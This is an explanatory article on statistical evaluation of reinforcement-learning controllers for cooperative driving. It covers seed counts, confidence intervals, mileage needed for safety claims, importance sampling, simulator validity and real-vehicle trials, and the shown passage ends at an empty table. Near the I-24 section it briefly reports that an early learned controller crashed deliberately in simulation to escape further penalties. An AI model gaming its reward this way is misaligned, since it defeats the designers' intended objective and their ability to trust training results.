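*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, turns the question round and asks how many seeds a claimed gain requires. The number per method is

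$$\frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain. With a spread of 5 points between seeds, a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. The spread in driving can be larger. At 8 points, a 5-point gain would take about 40 seeds.

An average over seeds can hide differences between trained agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a confidence interval, which describes how well researchers know the mean, from a tolerance interval, which describes how much individual trained agents differ. These differences matter to a carmaker because it installs one controller, and a method that usually produces excellent controllers but sometimes a dangerous one could still have a good average. The carmaker could also test several controllers and keep the best, if it then retests the chosen one on new episodes.

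### The same starts for every controller

Random starts add noise to a comparison, because one controller may by chance get harder starts than another. Researchers can remove much of this noise by using the same evaluation seeds for every controller.

Testing two controllers from the same random starts can make a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose controller A crashes in 4 of 200 episodes and controller B in 10 of 200. If the starts were drawn separately, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten between equally good controllers. Now suppose both faced the same 200 starts, and B crashed in the four where A crashed and in six others. The results differ only on those six starts, and A did better on all of them. If two equally good controllers differed on six starts, the same controller would do better on all six only one time in 32. The same crash counts are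 therefore considerably stronger evidence against B when the starts are shared.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule. If two methods' scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ across $n$ shared seeds, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.9 between paired runs cuts the variance of the estimated difference to a tenth, which gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy by comparing two government policies on the same 22 random seeds. The interval for the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the same 44 runs were treated as independent. Only the paired analysis showed that inequality had fallen, because the unpaired interval includes zero.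 If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

Pairing runs, so that each controller faces the same random starts, also has some benefit in highway tests. If a start makes a crash unavoidable, every controller crashes, so that start doesn't affect the difference between their results. But two controllers soon move their cars differently, the surrounding traffic reacts, and the runs become less alike. Pairing should therefore help less in long episodes than in short ones.

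Using the same seed does not guarantee the same start. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset even when the scenario seed stays the same, so they fixed the traffic and created a fresh simulator for each episode. They also found that all their evaluation seeds mapped to training scenarios, so their results do not measure performance on unfamiliar roads.

Sharing evaluation seeds between methods does not remove the random variation from training. Sharma's two policies had nearly identical training set-ups, so a shared training seed led both towards similar solutions. Two driving methods with different networks would probably have little in common even with the same training seed.

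### IntNet as a worked case

The highway test in *IntNet* has four CAVs and four human-driven vehicles on four lanes. The human drivers follow IDM and MOBIL. The CAVs detect other cars within 80 metres, exchange messages within 60 metres and choose among the usual five commands. Each car predicts its own observations and likely actions two steps ahead and shares them. Parada and colleagues trained with three seeds and validated the results over 100 test episodes. These are the arrival rates in per cent:

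| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 10.3 ± 6.4 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 ± 6.1 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 10.5 ± 8.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 ± 8.4 | 41.0 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 7.6 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 75.4 ± 6.7 | 66.1 ± 10.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 5.9 | 93.2 ± 9.9 |

On the highway, IntNet leads the best rival, MAGIC, by 19.5 points. The paper does not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations over the three training seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from about 1 to 38 points. IntNet is probably better than MAGIC there, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. At the intersection, the lead is 14.3 points with a similar spread, and the same calculation gives an interval that includes zero.

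The spread also suggests that chance in training affects the results. If a controller succeeds 77.6 per cent of the time, its measured success rate would vary by about 4 points between tests of 100 episodes. MAGIC's spread of 8.1 points is about twice that, so its three controllers probably differed in quality.

It is unclear how many episodes each average covers. Three tests of 100 episodes can average 97.0 or 97.3 per cent, but not 97.1, so that figure must come from a different number of episodes or from counting something else, perhaps single cars. Parada and colleagues report collision rates only for the intersection, so readers cannot tell how many of the highway failures were crashes. They also chose the two-step prediction by comparing test success on the merging scenario, which may inflate IntNet's result there.

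The most useful missing comparison is with a car driven by IDM and MOBIL, which the simulator already includes. Eight cars on four lanes have plenty of room unless they start close together, so a baseline that fails in more than a third of these episodes, as three of the four do, may be weak.

### What statisticians recommend and what researchers do

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposes a routine that would suit highway tests. Researchers train each method ten times and test it at regular intervals on 32 episodes. They then test the best policy from each run on 320 episodes, so that a policy selected because of a lucky score loses that advantage. They report the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals and publish the code and raw data.

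Many of these intervals come from the bootstrap. To compute one for 100 test results, a program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and takes the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Google's *RLiable* (2021) recommends a version that resamples the runs separately for each task.

In *Multi-agent Path Finding for Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Yan, Zheng and Wu (2024) set a good example for repeating runs. They simulated an intersection in a modified highway-env, ran every setting on 100 evaluation seeds for 100 seconds each, and reported bootstrap intervals. Their best method let 2,160 cars an hour through, compared with 1,740 for a simple first-come, first-served rule. Both intervals were ±20, so the difference is clear. Two other methods, at 2,050 and 2,080, are much harder to tell apart. The planner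 follows a fixed algorithm, so there was no training to repeat.

For learned controllers, the program has to resample training runs, because resampling episodes would treat one lucky controller as many independent successes. Three training runs allow only ten different resamples, which is too few for a trustworthy interval. The bootstrap also fails if, say, 100 episodes produce no collisions, because no resample has a collision either and the interval runs from zero to zero. The rule of three works better in that case.

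Researchers have known about these problems for years. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to calculate in advance how many training seeds an experiment needs. Gorsane and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative MARL and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that few researchers had adopted the stricter methods, and that highly cited papers often used one, three or five seeds. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small test problems about 334,000 times each to learn the true averages, then checked how often bootstrap intervals from smaller samples missed them. The intervals became reliable only with 10 to 100 seeds per problem, depending on how they combined the scores.

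Recent papers vary in how many seeds they use and how fully they report the variation between runs. Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50, the same ones for all its variants. Tetteh and Fleming used ten on their hardest setting and only three on the easiest. They also retrained one set-up from scratch and found that its catastrophe rate moved by 7 to 8 points, not far short of the 12-point gain they reported. *MOVER* repeats its simulated drives with three training seeds but gives no spread between seeds for its other main tables. Hazra and colleagues tested their cooperative driving policies on ten episodes at each evaluation, and ten episodes without a collision would still be consistent with a true collision rate as high as 26 per cent.

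Choosing which results to report can distort a comparison as much as running too few random seeds. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison on 14 maps of a video game, in which the method QMIX beat another called VDN. They made the difference disappear by using only six of the maps, a typical number for papers in the field. A highway study that chooses its traffic densities after seeing the results could distort its comparison in the same way.

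Tuning also affects scores. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one training setting, the rewards of three methods on one task rose from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. A new method that its inventors have tuned for weeks will usually beat rivals left at their default settings.

The obstacle is mostly the amount of computing that training takes. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as is usual, and they suggest spending part of the effort on small controlled experiments that explain why a method works. Faster simulators also help. Tomilin and colleagues completed hundreds of training runs in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that an older simulator would have needed close to a year. Test episodes take much less computing than training, so even a highway study limited to three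 training runs should test each controller on more than 100 starts.

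## How much driving a safety claim needs

A set of test episodes with no collisions puts an upper bound on the collision rate per episode, but crash statistics for human drivers count crashes per mile. To compare the two, researchers have to convert episodes into exposure, the amount of driving over which collisions were counted.

A car driving at 25 m/s for 40 seconds covers one kilometre, so 100 crash-free episodes give about 100 km per car. On the 520-metre road of Zhou and colleagues, 100 episodes would give 52 km. An episode with four CAVs gives four vehicle-kilometres, but the cars share the same start and neighbours, so it is safer to count one kilometre.

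### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. If $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the number of clean miles that gives confidence $C$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

The rule of three also applies to miles driven. American drivers in 2013 had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars' rates are no higher takes 3.9 million miles without an injury and 275 million miles without a death, or about 6.3 million and 443 million one-kilometre episodes.

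These distances are minimums because they assume the cars never fail. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that fail 20 per cent less often than people. Such cars would have to drive 161 million miles to show that difference in injuries, and 11 billion miles to show it in deaths, with 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

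Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a lower figure for deaths, 30 million miles. They assume one death per million hours of driving, which at their assumed average of 30 mph is about three times RAND's rate per mile. Their figure is also only the average distance a car would drive per death it causes. A car with exactly that death rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving 30 million miles without causing a death, so a test of that length is too short for 95 per cent confidence.

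Some engineers want much more than human-level safety. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical systems must fail no more than around once per 100 million hours, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. At 25 m/s, a car would have to drive about 27 billion kilometres without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

### The newest crash rates

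NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports official figures of 1.19 deaths and 74 injured people per 100 million miles in 2024 (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). The death rate fell to 1.10 in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026), and the agency's early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

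Many crashes never reach the police. NSC, the National Safety Council, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, involving 23.3 million vehicles, while the official count is 6.18 million crashes involving 10.9 million vehicles. Dividing these totals by the 3.294 trillion miles that Americans drove gives the other rates in this table:

| What the rate counts | Rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Clean one-kilometre episodes |
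|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 473 million |
| Injured people, 2024 | 74 | 4.0 million | 6.5 million |
| Crashes with an injury, 2024 | 51 | 5.9 million | 9.5 million |
| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | 188 | 1.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, 2024 | 332 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Vehicles in any crash, 2024 | 707 | 0.42 million | 0.68 million |

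The choice of row affects the requirement far more than the choice of year. RAND's formula treats each injury as a separate event, but the average injury crash hurts 1.4 people. Counting injury crashes instead is more accurate and raises the requirement from 6.5 million to 9.5 million episodes.

A highway test usually records whether the test car was in a collision, however light, so the last row of the table is the closest match. It is also the easiest benchmark to meet, but 100 collision-free episodes rule out only collision rates more than about 7,000 times that row's rate. The table covers all roads, and highways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the benchmark for a highway controller should probably be stricter.

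### Why more episodes do not close the gap

A simulator could produce this many episodes. At 40 seconds each, 6.5 million episodes are about eight years of driving, which a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would finish in three days. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that after any change to a car's planning software, the miles already driven on the road no longer count as evidence and testing has to start again. A simulator could repeat the test quickly after each change.

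But the extra episodes all draw their starts from the same ranges and use the same simulated drivers. The measured rate therefore settles ever more precisely on the benchmark's collision rate, which may be far from the road's. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate these errors. With $\hat\theta_s$ for the measured rate, $\theta_s$ for the simulator's true rate and $\theta_r$ for the rate on real roads,

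$$\hat\theta_s - \theta_r = (\hat\theta_s - \theta_s) + (\theta_s - \theta_r)$$

More episodes shrink only the first bracket. (A third error comes in when researchers have to estimate $\theta_r$ from a limited amount of road driving.)

The remaining error can make the simulated crash rate too high or too low. If 5 per cent of the random starts make a crash unavoidable, the simulated rate cannot fall below one collision in 20 km, which is far higher than the rate for human drivers. If the simulated drivers never cut in close, as with highway-env's default settings, a controller that cannot handle a close cut-in may have a simulated rate of zero.

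Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking the simulator against real traffic once does not remove this error. Suppose engineers have shown that the simulator predicts the accident probability of one driving policy to within one in a billion. They then replace the policy, and the new one has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The earlier check did not require the simulator to reproduce people's reaction to that action, since the old policy never took it. If the simulator misses the accident entirely, its error is ten times the tolerance. The researchers conclude that proving a simulator faithful is as hard as proving the driving policy safe.

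They have an interest in this conclusion, because they work at Mobileye and propose a formal safety model as the alternative. Their argument shows only that such an error is possible, not how large it usually is. The risk is easy to see for cooperative controllers, though, because recorded traffic has no examples of people responding to CAVs that open gaps for one another. The simulator's lane-changing formula alone therefore determines how simulated drivers respond.

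Simulated miles could still contribute to a safety claim. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a Bayesian method that takes earlier evidence into account. It represents engineers' beliefs about a crash rate as two numbers, roughly a count of crashes and a distance driven. Each test adds its crashes to the first and its distance to the second.

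With no earlier evidence, a car needs 4.0 million injury-free miles for 95 per cent confidence that it matches the 2024 injury rate. One injury during the test raises the requirement to 6.4 million miles. If engineers credit the car with 3 million injury-free simulated miles, only about 1 million road miles remain. They cannot use the method to check whether the simulated miles deserve that credit, and any flaw in the simulator affects the result. Morton and colleagues assume that testing covers the car's intended driving conditions evenly, and warn that favouring some scenarios may lead to wrong conclusions.

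### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most simulated kilometres are uneventful, so a test that copies real traffic spends nearly all its time on driving in which no competent controller would crash. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, and then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate. The estimated crash probability is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

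where $x_i$ describes the traffic situation in run $i$, and $I$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. $f$ is the probability of that situation on real roads and $f^*$ its probability in the test. A situation that the test makes 500 times more common gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a close cut-in, and a controller crashes in 5 per cent of close cut-ins and never in other encounters. Its true crash rate is then 5 per 100,000 encounters. Plain random testing needs about $96/\gamma$ runs to estimate a rare probability $\gamma$ to within 20 per cent, which is enough to see about 96 crashes. For this controller, that is about 1.92 million runs.

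Now let half of the test runs be close cut-ins.

1. In 4,000 runs, 2,000 are close cut-ins, and about 100 of them end in a crash.
2. Each of these crashes has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
3. The weighted total is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. Dividing by 4,000 runs gives 5 per 100,000, the correct rate.

The estimate is about as precise as the one from plain testing, with 1/480 of the runs.

The method is weaker when a controller fails where nobody expects it to. Suppose the controller also crashes in one ordinary encounter in 100,000. The true rate is then 6 per 100,000, but the 2,000 ordinary runs will almost certainly include no crash, and the estimate will stay near 5. If a crash did occur in those runs, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and the estimate would jump to 55 per 100,000. The average over many tests would still be right, but the estimate from a single test would be either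 slightly too low or far too high.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test that skips ordinary traffic because it looks safe would miss these crashes.

Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into steps that happen more often. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a way to turn one hard estimate into several easier ones. Suppose a gap falls below 10 metres in a tenth of runs, and below 5 metres in a tenth of those. If a tenth of these then reach 2 metres, and a tenth of those end in contact, the crash probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Each step starts from states reached in the previous step. With 1,000 runs per step, the method gives a rough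 estimate after 4,000 runs. Plain random testing would probably produce no crashes in that many runs.

### Lane-change tests and their speed-ups

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied importance sampling to cut-ins. They took 403,581 lane changes from a large trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which cameras on 98 ordinary cars recorded other drivers moving in front of them. They built their model from the 173,692 cases in which the recording car was closing in on the car that had changed lanes.

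The model describes a cut-in by the speed of the car changing lanes, its distance from the car behind and the time to collision, all at the moment it crosses the line. The researchers fitted one curve to the distances and another to the times to collision, and drew the speeds directly from the recordings. They then skewed both curves towards short distances and times, using an automatic search to find the skew that made the estimate most efficient.

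With the skewed curves, they estimated a simulated automated car's conflict, crash and injury rates 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than plain testing would. They report that 1,000 miles in the accelerated simulation expose the car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on the road.

The study's 20,000-fold speed-up applies only to frontal collisions after unsafe cut-ins, so it can't be used to cut RAND's 3.9 million miles to 195. Ding Zhao and colleagues estimate that the United States has 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year, roughly 4 to 11 per cent of the police-reported crashes in 2013. The tests don't cover the other 90 per cent or so. The car that cuts in also keeps a constant speed, so the tests leave out drivers who cut in and then brake.

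More recently, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied the idea to real driving software, testing a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated highway cut-in.

The 2026 paper also added errors to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle was. Two search methods, one of them based on a generative model, found rare failures that plain random testing had missed. Earlier demonstrations had used simple planners such as the IDM formula, so this is useful evidence that the approach also works on stronger software. Calculating a crash rate from these failures would still require giving each one the right weight.

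*Behavioral Safety Assessment* extends the method from a single manoeuvre to whole stretches of traffic. It builds simulated traffic from recorded driving, makes dangerous behaviour by the other vehicles more frequent, and reweights the results accordingly. The test doesn't require access to the self-driving system's software, so an outside body could run it.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

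The weights depend on $f$, the frequency of each situation on real roads. In the two-scenario example, suppose close cut-ins really make up three encounters in 1,000 instead of one. The true crash rate is then 15 per 100,000, but the test still gives 5, with an error margin of about 1. Running the test longer would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

The frequency of dangerous situations is the hardest to estimate because recordings contain few of them. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the common cases and extend it to the rare ones. Ding Zhao and colleagues found that two curves, an exponential and a Pareto, fitted their closing data almost equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity. Curves that give similar results for ordinary driving can give very different probabilities for extreme cases. The probability of a value more than ten times the mean is about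 1 in 22,000 with an exponential curve, but about 1 in 1,800 with a Pareto curve that has the same mean and a slightly heavier tail (a shape value of 0.1), so the estimated number of extreme cut-ins would differ by a factor of 12.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) attributes the unrealistic collision rates of many traffic simulators to poor modelling of extreme behaviour. It notes that an earlier attempt got reasonable rates only by correcting the model's raw collision predictions by a factor spanning several orders of magnitude. The paper fits both ordinary and rare behaviour with a simple curve that has one or two parameters, and the resulting simulated crash rates per million miles are in line with real statistics. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* uses crash records instead.

 

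CrashSim, a 2026 method, looks up real crashes that resemble the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. That should make the dangerous behaviour more realistic, but crash records don't show how often drivers get into the same situation and avoid a crash.

A more cautious approach allows for the possibility that the assumed distribution $f$ is wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026), which presents a general method not specific to traffic, considers every distribution within a chosen distance of $f$. In effect, it counts outcomes close to the rare event as the event itself. A highway study could similarly count a run as a crash whenever two cars came within half a metre of each other. This would give a more conservative upper estimate, but someone has to choose the distance, and data on rare events are little help in choosing it.

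The frequencies also depend on the car under test. The Ann Arbor recordings show how often people cut in front of human drivers. A CAV that leaves longer gaps may face more cut-ins, and one in a tight platoon may face fewer. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* counts avoiding danger as part of safe driving, for example by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. Fixed weights from human driving don't account for whether a controller gets into danger more or less often than people do.

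### The call for a statistical foundation

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the 2016 lane-change study) argue that scenario-based testing, in which engineers test chosen dangerous situations instead of accumulating miles, lacks a statistical basis. There is no agreed rule for when to stop testing. Testing every cell in a grid of scenarios does not show how much risk remains, and nobody can yet calculate how much a simulator's flaws affect the estimated crash rate.

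They propose to measure the probability of failure per scenario, with each type of scenario weighted by how often it occurs:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, p_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the failure rate within scenario type $i$ and $p_i$ is that type's share of real driving. Most scenario tests report only the $\theta_i$.

They also question whether testing dangerous scenarios always makes cars safer. Suppose a controller has one fault, which shows up in 2 per cent of runs of one scenario type. Engineers can do 1,000 runs, either divided equally among 20 scenario types or drawn at random from ordinary driving.

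| Share of ordinary driving that is the faulty type | Chance of finding the fault, equal division | Chance of finding the fault, random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% | 2% |
| 40% | 64% | 99.97% |

Equal division is far better at finding the rare fault, but random driving is better at finding the common one, which causes 400 times as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such faults does little for safety. This is a reason for highway studies to run both kinds of test and report them separately.

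Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* estimates an overall crash rate from reweighted traffic, which answers the question of remaining risk if its model of traffic is right. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect the real world. It describes a test set in which only 4 scenarios were distinct, and the other 48 differed from these only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. Treating all 52 as independent would make the error margin much too small.

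Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring a simulator's error by comparing its near-miss rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). To pass, the simulator must give 95 per cent confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points. It fails because the confidence is only 83 per cent, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this only to 91 per cent. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. The engineers then run it 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83 per cent, with an interval from 2.69 to 2.98.

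That narrow interval describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a real rate from about 2.1 to 5.4 per cent, and the 50,000 simulated runs do not narrow that range. Zhao and colleagues say that applying the simulated result to real roads requires further evidence of the simulator's accuracy.

The comparison also depends on near misses being fairly common. If each road scenario were one kilometre of ordinary American driving, 500 of them would contain about 0.002 crashes on average. The road sample would almost certainly have none, and any simulator that rarely produced a crash would appear to agree with it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate simulator can pass in this way when the sample is small. They propose combining the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed, but leave this to future work.

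## Where simulation has been checked against real vehicles

Measuring a simulator's error requires real vehicles. Researchers have tested their controllers on model cars, single cars on closed tracks, about 20 cars in a ring and 100 cars in rush-hour traffic.

### Model cars in a roundabout

In *Experimental Validation of a Real-Time Optimal Controller for Coordination of CAVs*, Chalaki, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2020) sent nine model cars through a roundabout in the University of Delaware's 1:25 scale smart city. The cars entered on three paths, timed so that some would collide without control.

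The controller uses planning rather than a learned policy. When a car nears the roundabout, it fetches the planned paths of the cars already there, works out the earliest time it can exit without breaking a safety limit, and follows that plan to the end. One limit sets a following distance that grows with speed. Another keeps any two cars at least one second apart wherever their paths cross. The planner assumes that messages arrive instantly and that each car follows its plan perfectly.

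The cars' exit times differed from the plan by 1.4 to 4 per cent of the travel time, and Chalaki and colleagues report no collisions in five runs. But one car came a full car length (20 centimetres) closer to the car ahead than the limit allowed, and two cars passed a crossing point less than the required second apart. The limit at that speed was about three car lengths, so the error used up a third of it. If the limit had been one car length, the same error could have caused a crash. Neither breach would occur in a simulation that moves every car exactly as planned.

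Five runs without a collision are too few to show how often such cars would collide, since they are consistent with a collision rate as high as 45 per cent. Model cars can also brake harder for their size than real ones. Chalaki and colleagues convert speeds to full size by multiplying by 25, so 0.42 m/s becomes 24 mph. The same conversion turns their braking limit of 0.45 m/s² into about 11 m/s², which is more than tyres allow on a dry road. A model car could therefore avoid crashes that a real car could not.

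Learned policies can fail more badly outside the simulator. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2019) used the same model town to test two policies trained in Flow to control how groups of cars enter a roundabout. Both worked in simulation, but on the model cars the policy trained on perfect data had collisions, while the one trained with random noise in its observations and commands had none.

Hu's collision counts come from simulated lane changes on a two-lane loop that also exists in miniature. The loop's map comes from the CPM Lab, a model-car laboratory at RWTH Aachen University, and repeating the runs on the model cars would be an obvious next step.

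### A real car among simulated ones

A full-size car can drive on an empty track while a computer simulates the traffic around it. In *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), a real car followed 14 simulated vehicles along a one-lane road with four simulated intersections. The researchers ran each experiment once in each direction and averaged the two, because slope and weather alone changed fuel economy by 2 to 3 per cent.

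This method, called vehicle-in-the-loop testing, checks the real car's engine, brakes and software, all of which highway-env replaces with a few equations. It doesn't check the simulated drivers, which still follow a formula. It would suit tests of cooperative lane changes well, because hitting a simulated car does no damage, but this experiment had only one lane.

*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) gives field results from Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. An Audi A3 under the optimal controller went 20 per cent further on the same energy than it did with a human driver and took 17 per cent less time. The energy gain ranged from 13 per cent in the roundabout to 30 per cent in a zone where cars had to slow down.

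Those are good results for one car, but according to *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019), conclusions from field tests with a few connected and automated vehicles may not apply to traffic as a whole.

### One automated car on a ring

The best-known trial put one automated car among about 20 ordinary ones. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, used a single-lane circular track 260 metres around, a real version of the ring that Wu and colleagues simulated in Flow. They told the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened ahead, so that nobody would smooth out stop-and-go waves on purpose. The waves appeared in every run.

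The researchers ran three experiments. In experiment A, the FollowerStopper algorithm, which Wu and colleagues also tested in Flow, set the speed of the automated car, while a trained driver steered. It holds a desired speed, which an observer chooses, as long as the gap ahead is large enough. Three distances determine what counts as large enough:

$$\Delta x_k = \Delta x_k^0 + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d_k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

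Here $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead, or zero if it is falling behind. The constants $\Delta x_k^0$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the braking rates $d_k$ are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². If the car is closing in at 3 m/s, the three distances are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. Beyond 15 metres the car keeps its desired speed, and below 7.5 metres the commanded speed is zero. In between, as the gap grows, the commanded speed rises gradually from zero to the speed of the car ahead, and then to the desired speed.

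In experiment B, a trained person drove in the same way without the algorithm. In experiment C, a second algorithm calculated the desired speed itself by averaging the car's speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

| Experiment | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Heavy braking events per car per km | Change in traffic flow |
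|---|---|---|---|
| A: algorithm, speed chosen by an observer | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−99%) | +14% |
| B: trained human driver | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76%) | +10% |
| C: algorithm, speed chosen by itself | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74%) | −3% |

The figures usually quoted for this trial, for example in a review by Piccoli (2023) in *Control of multi-agent systems*, are 43 per cent less fuel and 98 per cent less heavy braking. They come from the best 55 seconds of the best experiment. When the observer returned to the same desired speed later in that run, fuel use was 16.7 litres, a saving of 32 per cent. After the algorithm was switched off and the wave came back, fuel use averaged 17.4 litres over the last 104 seconds, far below the 24.6 litres of the first wave. Uncontrolled traffic evidently varies a lot from one minute to the next, and each experiment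 is a single run.

The smoothing effect is convincing because it appeared in all three experiments and the wave returned when control ended. Experiment B shows that the benefit comes from driving at a steady average speed, which a person can do without automation.

The ring also provides a rough check on the simulated drivers. With 22 cars on 260 metres, the measured traffic flow in experiment C implies an average speed of about 5.8 m/s while the waves were present. The formula in Flow gives at most 4.82 m/s on a ring of that length, even in perfectly smooth traffic. The real drivers were about 20 per cent faster than that maximum, presumably because they followed more closely than the simulated drivers do.

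Stern and colleagues did not set out to measure crash risk. The automated car drove half a car's width further out than the others to give the driver behind room to swerve, and each experiment lasted at most ten minutes at city speeds.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Some of the same researchers then tested the idea on a busy highway, Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with Nissan, General Motors and Toyota, ran 100 cars there. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A central server collected traffic speeds, some about three minutes old, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A small computer in each car adjusted the cruise control while a human driver steered.

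Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the cars did not exchange data. They trained the controller as a single agent, with one automated car and 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The trial therefore tested many cars running the same program under a shared plan, not cooperation in which one car gives way so that another can move.

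The simulator used to produce this controller had a single lane. The leading car replayed one of 60 real drives that the team had recorded on the same interstate over 8.8 hours. The automated car drove behind it, ahead of cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Lee and colleagues chose one lane because simulating thousands of cars on the full 14 kilometres would have been slow. Their simulator ran 2,000 steps a second.

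Jang and colleagues report that their first controller learned to crash in simulation to avoid further penalties, a flaw in reward design that can also affect highway benchmarks. The second controller still crashed. The third, whose reward was based on the fuel use of the whole line of vehicles and not just its own, did not crash.

To make its final choice, the team compared two versions of the speed planner and 12 car controllers in three simulated situations. The learned low-speed controller raised fuel economy by 23 per cent in stop-and-go waves and by 8 per cent at a bottleneck. In free-flowing traffic it slowed all vehicles by 28 per cent, so the team used a second learned controller above 60 mph. In a congested scenario with 4 per cent automated cars, the combination improved the fuel economy of all the traffic by 9.1 per cent. These predictions depend on how the simulated drivers behave,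 and the team had deliberately chosen driver settings that make waves grow.

The road exposed problems that the simulator could not contain:

| Day | Cars using the learned controller | Faults that the team recorded |
|---|---|---|
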